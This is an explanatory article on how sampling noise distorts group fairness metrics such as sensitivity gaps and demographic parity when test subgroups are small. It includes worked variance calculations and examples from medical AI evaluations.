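# Sampling noise in group fairness metrics: small test subgroups and concentration bounds

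## Group fairness metrics and the sample they are computed from

A group fairness metric is a number that compares how a predictive model treats two or more groups of people, or how well it works for them. Researchers use such metrics to check, for instance, whether software that looks for disease in X-rays misses more sick patients among women than among men. An average over all patients can hide a poor result in one group. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) considered a chest X-ray product whose sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) averaged 84% across 27 validation studies. Women made up 47% of the patients, and the researchers calculated that the product's sensitivity among women could be as low as 66% without changing the average.

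In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) counted 63 fairness metrics, all but two of which compare groups. Much less work has gone into how far a metric's value depends on which patients happened to be in the data. Even when the model does not change, the value can vary considerably from one set of patients to the next, especially when one of the groups is small.

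### From a score to a test set

Most of these metrics apply to classifiers. A binary classifier sorts each case into one of two classes, here "sick" and "healthy". It usually first computes a score between 0 and 1 from the patient's data, which estimates the probability that the patient is sick. It then flags the patient as sick if the score reaches a threshold. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) sets the threshold at 0.5. A clinic might prefer a lower threshold, which would catch more sick patients but also raise more false alarms. All the metrics defined below depend on the threshold, so the model and its threshold stay fixed from here on.

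Developers measure how well a classifier works on a test set, a collection of patients whose true condition they know and whose records they did not use to train the model. But they want to know how well it will work on future patients. Ji and colleagues therefore treat each test case as an independent random draw from the population for which they want to assess the model's fairness. This population may well differ from the one that supplied the training data. The test set is a sample, and a second sample of the same size from the same population would contain different patients.

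In a hypothetical test set of 300 patients, 270 belong to group A and 30 to group B. One patient in five is sick in each group, so A has 54 sick patients and 216 healthy ones, while B has 6 and 24. The model's true sensitivity is 0.8 in both groups, meaning that over very many patients it would detect four in five of the sick. The model is therefore exactly fair in sensitivity, and any difference in sensitivity between the groups in the test set is due to chance in which patients were sampled.

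Three hundred is a realistic size for a test sample. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. Only 323 summaries gave a sample size. The median was 300, with an interquartile range (the span of the middle half) of 135 to 700 and a full range of 5 to 374,160. It is unclear whether these are training or test samples, because the abstract refers to the training sample and the results section only to the sample. However, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, looked specifically at evaluation samples for 130 devices from 2015 to 2020. Sizes were missing for 59 devices, and the median for the other 71 was also 300.

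Newer figures do not suggest that samples have grown much. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the devices on the market by December 2025 to registered trials (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Nine of those trials had fewer than 100 participants and another 16 had between 100 and 500. A trial is not quite the same as a test set, but these sample sizes are of the same order of magnitude as the earlier figures.

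A group of 10% is realistic. Walston and colleagues found that, in radiology studies that reported patients' race or ethnicity, a typical dataset was 64.8% White and the next largest group, Asian patients, had a median share of 14%. In a sample of 300 patients, that share would be 42 people, and the remaining groups would have fewer.

### Group rates and group gaps

A group rate is a proportion computed within one group. Four of them matter most:

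- The positive prediction rate is the share of all the group's patients whom the model flags as sick. Software documentation often calls it the selection rate.
- Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of the group's sick patients whom the model flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of the group's healthy patients whom the model flags, wrongly.
- The positive predictive value is the share of the flagged patients in the group who really are sick.

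Each rate has its own denominator, the number of patients it is calculated from, which is easy to overlook for a small group. Group B has 30 patients, but only the 6 who are sick count towards its sensitivity. Suppose that in one test set the model flags 5 of the 6 sick patients in B, 43 of the 54 in A, and one in eight healthy patients in each group. The rates are then as follows, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

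| Group rate | Denominator | Group B | Group A | B minus A, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prediction rate | all patients | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 70 of 270 (25.9%) | +0.7 |
| Sensitivity | sick patients | 5 of 6 (83.3%) | 43 of 54 (79.6%) | +3.7 |
| False positive rate | healthy patients | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 27 of 216 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Positive predictive value | flagged patients | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 43 of 70 (61.4%) | +1.1 |

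The last column lists group gaps, which are differences between two groups' rates. A gap can be reported with its sign, as here, or as an absolute value. With more than two groups, analysts often report the largest gap, which is the highest group rate minus the lowest and is never negative.

The gap in positive prediction rates is called the demographic parity difference. Fairlearn, an open-source fairness package, defines it as the largest selection rate minus the smallest, so 0 means equal rates. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* lists independence, group fairness, statistical parity and disparate impact as other names for demographic parity, although "group fairness" usually covers the whole family of metrics and "disparate impact" often means a ratio. The demographic parity difference does not depend on whether patients are sick, which is a serious limitation for a diagnostic tool.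 As Matos and colleagues point out, even a perfectly accurate model would show a difference whenever the disease is more common in one group.

The remaining three gaps do use the patients' true condition. Sensitivity is equal across groups under "equal opportunity", and both sensitivity and the false positive rate are equal under "equalized odds". Equality of positive predictive value is called "predictive parity". The corresponding metrics are the differences in the table. A gap in sensitivity means that sick patients go undetected more often in one group than in the other, while a gap in positive predictive value means that a positive result is less likely to be correct for one of the groups.

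Some analysts divide the rates instead of subtracting them. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* defines the demographic parity ratio as the smallest positive prediction rate divided by the largest, so a value of 1 means the rates are equal. In the table, the ratio is 25.9/26.7, or 0.97. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) always divides the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's, and compares the result with 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule" of American employment practice. The rule is a common yardstick, but Matos and colleagues warn that passing or failing it does not settle whether a model breaks US disparate impact law.

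### The true value and the estimate

Every number in the table is an estimate. Ji and colleagues describe the true value of a metric as the value one could measure on an infinitely large test sample. For sensitivity in group B, the true value is the probability that the model flags a sick patient from B, which is 0.8 in the example. The estimate is 5/6, because the model flagged 5 of the 6 sick patients from B in the test set. Sampling noise is the change in a metric that comes only from which patients happened to be in the test set. It is the only reason the table shows a sensitivity gap of 3.7 points when the true gap is zero.

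Replacing a single patient can change such an estimate substantially. If one of the five sick patients whom the model detected in B were replaced by another sick patient whom it misses, and the test set were otherwise unchanged, sensitivity in B would drop by 17 percentage points, from 5 of 6 (83%) to 4 of 6 (67%). The gap with A would go from 3.7 points in B's favour to 13 points against B. The same replacement in group A would lower A's sensitivity by less than 2 points, so it would take nine of them to match the effect of one in B.

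B's other rates have larger denominators and change less. The positive prediction rate falls by about 3 points and the positive predictive value by about 5, while the false positive rate stays the same because no healthy patient was involved. But the demographic parity ratio falls from 0.97 to 0.90, and a second missed patient would lower it to 0.77, so two patients out of 300 would be enough to push it below the four-fifths threshold.

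The estimated sensitivity in B also can't equal the true value of 80%, because 80% of six sick patients is 4.8, which is not a whole number. The closest possible estimates are 67% (four patients detected) and 83% (five detected).

Statisticians describe this scatter by imagining test sets drawn repeatedly from the same population. If the model detects each sick patient with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and B has six sick patients in every test set, then B's estimated sensitivity will be 100% in about 26% of the test sets and 67% or lower in about 34%. The variance of the estimate is the average squared distance between the individual estimates and their mean. Squared percentage points are hard to interpret, so people mostly use the square root, called the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated test sets of the same kind. Lum, Zhang and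 Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, distinguish the standard error, which applies to the group's estimated rate, from the spread among individual patients, with which it is often confused. The standard error of the estimated sensitivity is about 16 percentage points in B and about 5 in A.

In practice there is only one test set, and a confidence interval is a range calculated from it. If we drew many test sets and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95% describes the method and does not imply that any one interval, once calculated, has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

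An interval around a fairness metric can change the conclusion about a model or dataset. Besse and colleagues computed the ratio of favourable outcomes between applicants of different origin in the German Credit data, a standard collection of 1,000 loan applications. The ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.87. The estimate falls below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, but the data are compatible with a true ratio on either side of it, so they are weaker evidence of a violation than the estimate alone suggests.

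Ji and colleagues drew repeated random samples from four real datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. From each dataset, they drew 1,000 test sets of 50, 100 and 200 labelled cases and computed the difference in sensitivity between groups each time. They treated the difference on the full test data as the true difference. Many of the estimates were two or three times the true difference or more, and a fairly large share had the wrong sign, so the group with the lower sensitivity appeared to have the higher one.

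They also simulated a case with true sensitivities of 95% and 90%, in which the smaller group makes up 20% of the data and 20% of each group are positive cases. An analyst would need at least 96,000 labelled cases to have a 95% chance of estimating the 5-point gap to within one percentage point. The total is this large partly because the smaller group's sensitivity is computed only from its positive cases, which number about 3,840.

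Fairness research was slow to adopt these established statistical ideas. Most of the definitions above date from 2012 to 2017, and at first researchers largely reported the metrics without any measure of uncertainty. Besse and colleagues complained in July 2018 that fairness criteria were "often used as a score without statistical control", though they acknowledged that some earlier work had supplied tests or confidence bounds. Later that year, *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) addressed groups defined by several attributes at once, such as race and gender, where the data per group shrink quickly as attributes are added.

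Lum and colleagues noted in 2022 that the Fairlearn software package still gave no measure of uncertainty for its disparity figures. The package could produce confidence intervals by 2025, when Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues published *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, but they objected to the common habit of comparing a metric with a fixed cut-off, which treats a group of 10 people the same as a group of 10,000. Matos and colleagues found in 2026 that fairness metrics for clinical prediction models still rarely come with confidence intervals, even though the groups they compare are typically small and very unequal in size.

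## How much a gap fluctuates when a subgroup is small

An analyst can calculate how much a gap between groups will fluctuate without needing a second test set. The calculation uses each group's true rate, or a guess at it, and the number of people in that rate's denominator. Within each group, the denominator counts everyone for demographic parity, sick people for sensitivity, healthy people for the false positive rate, and flagged people for the positive predictive value.

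Equalized odds compares both sensitivity, which is calculated from sick patients, and the false positive rate, which is calculated from healthy ones, so each group has two denominators. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, measure the equalized odds gap as the larger of the two differences between groups, and use the number of sick patients in the smaller group, not its total size, as the effective sample size. That is reasonable when sick patients are the minority, but if most of the group is sick, the false positive rate is the less reliable of the two because it is calculated from only a few healthy patients.

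### The standard error of a gap

Give each sick patient in group B a 1 if the model flags them and a 0 if it misses them. B's sensitivity is the average of these scores. If the true sensitivity is p, a score lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Adding up n independent scores multiplies the variance by n, and dividing the total by n divides the variance by n², so

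variance of a group rate = p(1 − p) / n

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies the same step to any metric that averages over a group's records. The variance of the average is the variance of a single record's value divided by the number of records. The standard error is the square root of that result, so halving the standard error takes four times as many records.

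Groups A and B contain different patients, so their errors are independent. The variances of independent quantities add up even when we subtract one quantity from the other:

variance of a gap = p(1 − p) / n for group B + p(1 − p) / n for group A

In the example, the true sensitivity is 0.8 in both groups. B has 6 sick patients, so its estimated sensitivity has a variance of 0.16/6 = 0.0267 and a standard error of 0.163. A has 54, so its variance is 0.0030 and its standard error is 0.054. The variances add up to 0.0296, so the gap has a standard error of 0.172, and B accounts for 90% of the variance. Adding 54 sick patients to A would lower the standard error of the gap only to 0.168, while adding 6 to B would lower it to 0.128. If B stays at 6 sick patients, the standard error cannot fall below 0.163, however many patients A has.

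Although the true gap is zero, the estimated gap has a standard error of 17 percentage points and exceeds 10 points in either direction in more than half of all test sets. In 34% of test sets, the model catches at most 4 of B's 6 sick patients, which would suggest a deficit of 13 points or more against A's expected 80%.

If the true rates are the same in both groups and the denominators are those in the earlier table, the other gaps in the example fluctuate as follows:

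| Group rate | True rate | Denominators, B and A | Standard error of B's rate, in points | Standard error of the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prediction rate | 26% | 30 and 270 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 6 and 54 | 16.3 | 17.2 |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 24 and 216 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Positive predictive value | 61.5% | 8 and 70 | 17.2 | 18.2 |

The gap in positive predictive value is the noisiest, even though its denominators are slightly larger than those of sensitivity, because p(1 − p) is largest at a rate of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. For the same reason, the false positive rate fluctuates less than the positive prediction rate despite its smaller denominators.

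The scatter in a measured gap is often lopsided, which the standard error does not capture. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, simulated predictions about students, with the same 10% error rate in a small group and a large one. They repeated each set-up 100 times. When the small group had 10 members out of 1,000 and 30% of each group were positive cases, the middle 90% of the gaps in false positive rate ran from −11.5 to +18.8 points. The small group had about seven negative cases, so the ends of that range correspond roughly to no false alarms and two. The range extends further upwards because a false positive rate cannot fall below zero.

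In practice, analysts don't know p, so they use the estimate in its place. This fails in the 26% of test sets where the model catches all 6 of B's sick patients. The estimate is then 100%, and the formula gives a standard error of zero for a rate based on six people. Exact and Bayesian intervals avoid this problem.

### When the denominator is random or zero

So far the denominators have been fixed, but researchers usually choose how many patients to test, and the number who are sick varies by chance. If B has 30 patients and each has a one-in-five chance of being sick, B will have 6 sick patients on average, but 3 or fewer in about 12% of test sets.

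Having fewer sick patients in the test set raises the variance by more than having extra ones lowers it, because the variance is proportional to 1/n. Going from 6 sick patients to 3 doubles it, while going from 6 to 9 cuts it by only a third. Averaged over all possible counts above zero, the standard error of B's sensitivity is 0.178 instead of 0.163, and that of the gap is about 0.187 instead of 0.172. The larger figures are appropriate for planning a study. Once the test set exists, the analyst knows that B has 6 sick patients and can use 0.163. The number of flagged patients also varies between test sets, and it depends on the clinic's threshold.

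If the disease is rare, the denominator of a small group's sensitivity may be zero. When one patient in twenty is sick, a group of 30 contains no sick patients in about 21% of test sets. Its sensitivity is then 0/0, so both the sensitivity and the gap are undefined. A program that records the sensitivity as 0 would report a large gap that does not exist.

Dropping the group avoids the false number but leaves the group unchecked. *P-WIN deployment*, a 2026 evaluation of a model that predicts when children in intensive care will deteriorate, excluded every subgroup with fewer than 10 deterioration events from its fairness analysis. The rule is statistically sensible, but it means the analysis doesn't cover the smallest groups.

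### AUC needs both the sick and the healthy

Some audits compare the groups' AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on a threshold. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every sick patient scores higher than every healthy one.

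To estimate AUC within a group, software compares each sick patient's score with each healthy patient's. Group B's 6 sick and 24 healthy patients form 144 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, since one sick patient with an unusually low score can distort all 24 pairs that include them. The variance of the estimate is approximately the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as the number of sick patients grows and another that shrinks as the number of healthy patients grows. If either number is very small, increasing the other does little to reduce the variance.

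Choi and colleagues simulated AUC gaps between two groups that both had a true AUC of 0.6, with 10 people in the small group. When one in ten people in each group was a positive case, the middle 90% of the gaps ran from −0.56 to +0.40. When four in ten were positive, the range was −0.23 to +0.29, so it narrowed by almost half with no change in the small group's size.

When the true AUC was 0.9 and one case in ten was positive, the gaps ranged from −0.34 to +0.12. The small group's AUC could fall much further than it could rise, because AUC cannot exceed 1. Under these conditions, large errors are much more likely to make a fair model look biased against the small group than in its favour.

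### One model, resampled patients

Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, measured the fluctuation for a model that predicts whether intensive care patients will die in hospital. They kept the model fixed and imitated new test sets with 1,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the patients in the existing test set. Their metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity; higher values are better.

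| Group | Test patients | Deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,229 | 253 | 0.56 to 0.67 |
| Black | 270 | 24 | 0.23 to 0.63 |
| Hispanic | 106 | 8 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| Asian | 61 | 9 | 0.26 to 0.94 |

The Black patients had about a tenth as many deaths as the White patients, and their interval is 3.6 times as wide. The square-root rule would predict a factor of 3.2 if only the number of deaths mattered, so it works quite well even for this more complicated metric.

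The model's estimated score is highest for Hispanic patients, at 0.77 compared with 0.62 for White patients, but the Hispanic estimate depends on eight deaths, and its interval contains the entire interval for White patients. Roller and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups, or between White and Asian patients. They did find that the model performs significantly better for White than for Black patients. Part of that difference may arise because the metric tends to be lower where deaths are rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died compared with 11% of the White patients.

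### New splits and retrained models

Other researchers split a dataset into training and test data several times and train a new model for each split. The scatter they observe combines sampling noise with real differences between the models.

Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, did this on a large scale with Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 online biographies. The task was to predict which of 28 occupations a person has. Jourdan drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, and kept the share of men and women in every occupation the same as in the full data. Jourdan then trained a model on 70% of each sample and tested it on the other 30%. At the four sizes, the test sets contained 41, 115, 334 and 903 predicted surgeons.

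In the smaller samples, even the direction of the gap was unreliable. Most of the sensitivity gaps for surgeons disadvantaged women, but some disadvantaged men, so a company with a single sample of 10,000 biographies could have drawn either conclusion. A sample of that size included 51 women surgeons, so sensitivity for women would have been measured on only about 15 people in the test set.

Jourdan also found that the gap in positive prediction rates varied far less than the gaps in sensitivity and predictive value, and recommends it for small datasets. This result follows from the variance formula, which also gives a reason to doubt the recommendation. The denominator of the positive prediction rate is everyone of one gender, and the rate is very low for a rare occupation, since 41 predicted surgeons in a test set of 3,000 is only 1.4%. The difference between two such low rates can't be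 large in absolute terms, but it can still be large relative to the rates themselves, because a few more or fewer women among the 41 would change the women's rate a lot. And even a steady gap in positive prediction rates can't replace a sensitivity gap if the worry is that the model overlooks qualified women.

Even this steadier metric can lead to opposite conclusions on different splits of the same data. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, 20 times and retrained their model each time. For one small group, the gap in positive prediction rates would have violated a fixed limit in about half of the splits.

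In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026) used records of 768 women to test whether a training method that hides patients' ages from part of the model would even out its sensitivity across three age groups. Only 13 of the 154 patients in their main test set were over 50, and 9 of those had diabetes. Classifying one of those 9 differently would change the group's measured sensitivity by about 11 percentage points.

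The new method raised sensitivity in the over-50s from 56% to 78%, a difference of two patients. It also detected one fewer patient among the under-30s, and the largest gap between age groups rose from 10 to 22 points. Only 4 of the over-50s were healthy, so a single patient changed that group's false positive rate from 75% to 50%.

The researchers then repeated everything on five new splits. The standard model's sensitivity in the over-50s ranged from 56% to 100%. The largest gap averaged 33 points with the standard model and 30 with the new one. Its standard deviation was more than 27 points for both, so the 2.5-point improvement can't be distinguished from noise. Under the standard model, the over-50s had the lowest sensitivity of the three groups on the main test set but the highest on average over the five splits, at 74%, so an attempt to help the worst-served group could easily have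 picked the wrong one.

The five splits also provide a rough check on the variance formula. The table below compares the standard deviation Yata and colleagues observed for the standard model with the standard error calculated from the average sensitivity and the number of sick patients in the main test set.

| Age group | Test patients | Sick patients | Calculated standard error, in points | Observed standard deviation, in points |
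|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 72 | 16 | 12.4 | 14.1 |
| 30 to 50 | 69 | 29 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Over 50 | 13 | 9 | 14.5 | 18.6 |

The comparison is imprecise because there are only five splits, the models differ, and the test sets overlap. Still, the numbers are about the expected size and in the expected order. The two younger groups are almost the same size, but sensitivity varied twice as much among the under-30s, who had about half as many sick patients.

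### Verdicts based on few events

In *P-WIN deployment*, the model's sensitivity was 83% for white children and 57% for Black children. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .07), and the paper concludes that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". A nonsignificant difference does not support that conclusion here. The 95% interval for Black children runs from 33% to 81%, about the width that the variance formula gives for 16 events. With so few events, an observed gap of 26 points is compatible with a true gap of zero or of 40 points.

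A gap of similar size can be clear in a larger group. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* tested a model that detects obstructive lung disease on chest X-rays. Sensitivity was 43% for Asian patients (616 examinations) and 75% for White patients, a highly significant difference. The comparison between Black and White patients was inconclusive on every metric because the Black group had only 107 examinations.

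When denominators are small, technical details can also change an audit's verdict. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examined how running the same model with different numerical settings, such as lower precision, affects fairness audits. For a model of hospital readmission, sensitivity was estimated from 43 readmissions in one racial group and 31 in another. If the true sensitivity were 80% in both, the standard error of the gap would be about 9 points, nearly twice the audit's 5-point pass-fail limit. In one set of comparisons across the audit, 6 of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose bootstrap interval contained the limit changed with the numerical settings, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

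### Clinical language models

Evaluations of language models in medicine face the same problem, sometimes with even fewer patients. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues, 2026) adapted Llama models to find 13 symptoms in clinical notes. The 467 test notes came from 29 patients, 23 with a nerve stimulator and 6 from a surgical comparison group. Several notes from one patient carry less information than the same number from different patients. The surgical data included one Asian and two Black patients. Sensitivity for self-harm ranged from 50% to 100% across models and patient groups, but each group had only 2 to 4 cases. With two cases, sensitivity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers rightly call their comparisons between demographic groups exploratory.

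A bigger test set solves the problem only for the bigger groups. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested language models on 2,000 messages from 1,679 patients insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. Of these patients, 702 were African American and 697 were Caucasian, but only 62 were Hispanic and 30 were Asian. The denominators for sensitivity are even smaller, because they include only the messages that actually needed urgent attention.

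Language models also add fluctuation that doesn't depend on which patients are in the test set. Their output is usually partly random, so the same case can lead to different decisions. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 2.2% on whether to send a patient to intensive care to 17.9% on whether to advise caution with controlled drugs. Taking the majority decision from five runs removed 39% of the disagreement.

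If the agent sees each patient once, the variance formula already covers variation between patients and between runs, because each result is still a 0 or a 1 and p is the average over patients and runs. The run-to-run part can be estimated from how often two runs disagree. If the agent decides "yes" on a given case with probability q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of a single run. An average disagreement of 8.7% therefore means a run-to-run variance of about 0.044 per patient. For a sensitivity of 80%, that would be roughly a quarter of the total variance of 0.16. More runs on the same patients can reduce only this part, so reducing the rest requires more patients.

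## Why the largest gap among many groups overstates disparity

Sampling noise pushes a signed gap up in some test sets and down in others, so the errors cancel out on average. Analysts often report the absolute gap instead, and its errors don't cancel. The estimate is biased upward, meaning that it exceeds the true absolute gap on average.

Suppose two groups have the same true rate, and two test sets show gaps of +15 and −15 points. The signed gaps average zero, which is correct, but the absolute gaps average 15. Jensen's inequality generalises this. It applies to convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between two of their points. The average of such a function's values is at least as large as the function of the average. The absolute value is convex, so if D is the estimated signed gap and E stands for the average over repeated test sets,

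E|D| ≥ |E D| = true absolute gap

The left side is strictly larger whenever noise can flip the sign of the gap. In the running example, where B has 6 sick patients, A has 54 and the true sensitivity is 80% in both groups, the observed absolute gap averages about 14 points. The bias shrinks as the true gap grows, because noise then rarely flips the sign. If the standard error stayed at 17 points, the observed absolute gap would average 22 points for a true gap of 20, and almost exactly 40 for a true gap of 40.

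### More groups, larger gaps

The largest gap among several groups has a stronger upward bias than the gap between two. Take eight groups of 25 patients, each with an underlying positive prediction rate of 0.2. The standard error of each estimated rate is √(0.16/25) = 0.08. Noise has usually raised the highest estimate and lowered the lowest. For eight independent, normally distributed values, the expected distance between the highest and the lowest is 2.85 standard deviations, or 0.228 here. The exact binomial calculation gives 0.2245. A typical test set might therefore show 8 flagged patients in one group and 2 or 3 in another, even though the underlying rate is the same in all eight.

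Dividing the same patients into more groups makes the model look less fair. The table shows this effect for 200 patients when every group has a true rate of 0.2.

| Groups | Patients per group | Standard error of each rate, in points | Average largest gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 5.7 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 25 | 8.0 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 12.6 | 44.5 |

Smaller groups have noisier rates, and more groups mean more chances for an extreme value. The number of groups has a substantial effect on its own. With 25 patients in every group, the largest gap averages 9 points for two groups and 22.5 for eight.

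Groups multiply quickly when an audit combines attributes. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. The same bias affects audits that report only the worst group's performance. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), which describes a collection of image datasets, points out that expected worst-group accuracy falls as the number of groups rises, even if all the groups' results come from the same distribution.

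Very small groups can push the largest gap to its maximum. If a model misses the only sick patient in one group and detects the only one in another, the sensitivity gap is 100 points. Measurement choices can also change whether a method appears to reduce gaps. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a method that sets a separate decision threshold for each group. The gap in positive prediction rates started above 20 points in 14 combinations of model and dataset, and the method failed to reduce disparity in five of them. Each of those five results reversed under one of two checks, setting a minimum group size or fitting the thresholds on held-out data.

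In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) audited a model that predicts whether patients with glaucoma will need surgery within six months. The sensitivity gap was 8 points by race, 17 by gender and 33 across the four combinations of race and gender. They conclude that audits of single attributes can mask compounded inequities. But the three figures are not directly comparable, because noise alone produces a larger gap among four small groups than between two large ones. The four groups had 130 to 247 test patients each. If 19% of each group had surgery, as in the whole cohort, each group's sensitivity was estimated from only about 24 to 46 patients. A model that was equally sensitive for every group would then show an average largest gap of roughly 17 points across the four groups, compared with about 6 points by race.

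A gap of 33 points would still be unusual under those assumptions. Souligne and Subbian also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to simulate a fair model, and found disparities consistent with chance. But this test uses error rates estimated by a model instead of the raw sensitivities, and they warn that it tends to find disparities consistent with chance whenever group membership is only weakly related to the outcome. The evidence for a real difference is mixed.

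### Six measures with the same bias

Lum and colleagues examined six measures that each reduce a list of group rates to one number, and showed that the problem extends well beyond the largest gap.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Max-min difference | Highest rate minus lowest rate |
| Max-min ratio | Highest rate divided by lowest rate |
| Maximum absolute difference | Largest distance between any group's rate and the average rate |
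| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance between the groups' rates and the average rate |
| Variance | Sum of squared distances from the average rate, divided by the number of groups minus one |
| Generalized entropy index | An economic measure of inequality, based on each rate's ratio to the average rate |

Jensen's inequality proves that the mean absolute deviation is biased upward, and similar arguments work for the maximum absolute difference. For the variance, the exact size of the bias can be derived. The other measures are harder to treat mathematically, so all six were tested by simulation.

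The simulation split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, so group size fell from 1,000 to about 33. It spaced the groups' true performance evenly between a chosen lower limit and 0.9, and drew 1,000 test sets for each setting. All six measures overestimated the true disparity on average, and the bias grew with the number of groups. The bias remained even when the lower limit was also 0.9, which made the model exactly fair.

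This can mislead an analyst who compares attributes. If a text classifier's true performance varies equally across 15 age groups and 40 languages, the measures will tend to show more disparity by language. Lum and colleagues kept the groups equal in size, and they point out that the pattern does not always hold. An attribute with a few groups of very unequal size could produce more bias than one with many equal groups.

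The bias also limits what concentration inequalities can guarantee. They bound how far a metric is from its expected value, which here differs from the true value.

### Subtracting the noise

The variance is the most convenient of the six measures because its bias has a simple formula. Each observed rate is the true rate plus an independent error with an average of zero. With K groups, these errors raise the expected sum of squared distances from the average rate by (K − 1)/K times the sum of the groups' sampling variances. The factor is slightly below 1 because the average rate absorbs part of the errors. Dividing by K − 1 leaves the mean of the sampling variances, so

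expected observed variance = true variance between groups + mean sampling variance

The eight groups of 25 have the same true rate, so the true variance between them is zero, and each group's sampling variance is 0.0064. The observed variance between groups therefore averages 0.0064, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

Lum and colleagues correct the estimate by subtracting the noise:

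corrected variance = observed variance − mean of p̂(1 − p̂)/n

Here p̂ is a group's estimated rate and n is the denominator of that rate. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin popularised it in 1985 for meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

Setting negative variance estimates to zero brings back some upward bias when the true variance is near zero, because it removes negative errors but keeps positive ones. For the eight equal groups, the corrected variance is zero in more than half of all test sets and averages roughly a fifth of the uncorrected variance.

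### Why the bootstrap adds the noise twice

An analyst will also want an interval around the corrected variance. The usual bootstrap resamples the patients within each group many times and recalculates the variance each time. A 95% interval then runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

When Lum and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the corrected variance, the intervals were far too high because the observed rates already contain one round of sampling noise and resampling adds another. If a group has a true rate of 20% but an observed rate of 28%, the bootstrap rates scatter around 28%. The correction subtracts only one round of noise, so the other remains. A signed gap between two groups does not have this upward bias, because both rounds of noise average out to zero.

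The double correction follows from the variance of a bootstrap rate p*. Let p be the true rate and p̂ the observed one. For a fixed p̂, the variance of p* is p̂(1 − p̂)/n. Its average over test sets is slightly less than p(1 − p)/n, by a factor of 1 − 1/n, because p̂ itself varies. The variance of p̂ adds another p(1 − p)/n. The total is

variance of p* = 2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

For a group of 25 with a true rate of 0.2, this expression equals 0.0125, almost twice the original 0.0064. In each bootstrap sample, the double-corrected estimator therefore calculates the expression for each group, using p* in place of the unknown p, averages the results across groups, and subtracts that average from the variance.

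Lum and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 members each or between 10 and 90, and true performance was either 0.8 in every group or evenly spread from 0.1 to 0.9 across groups. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 repetitions.

| Group sizes | True performance | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
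|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

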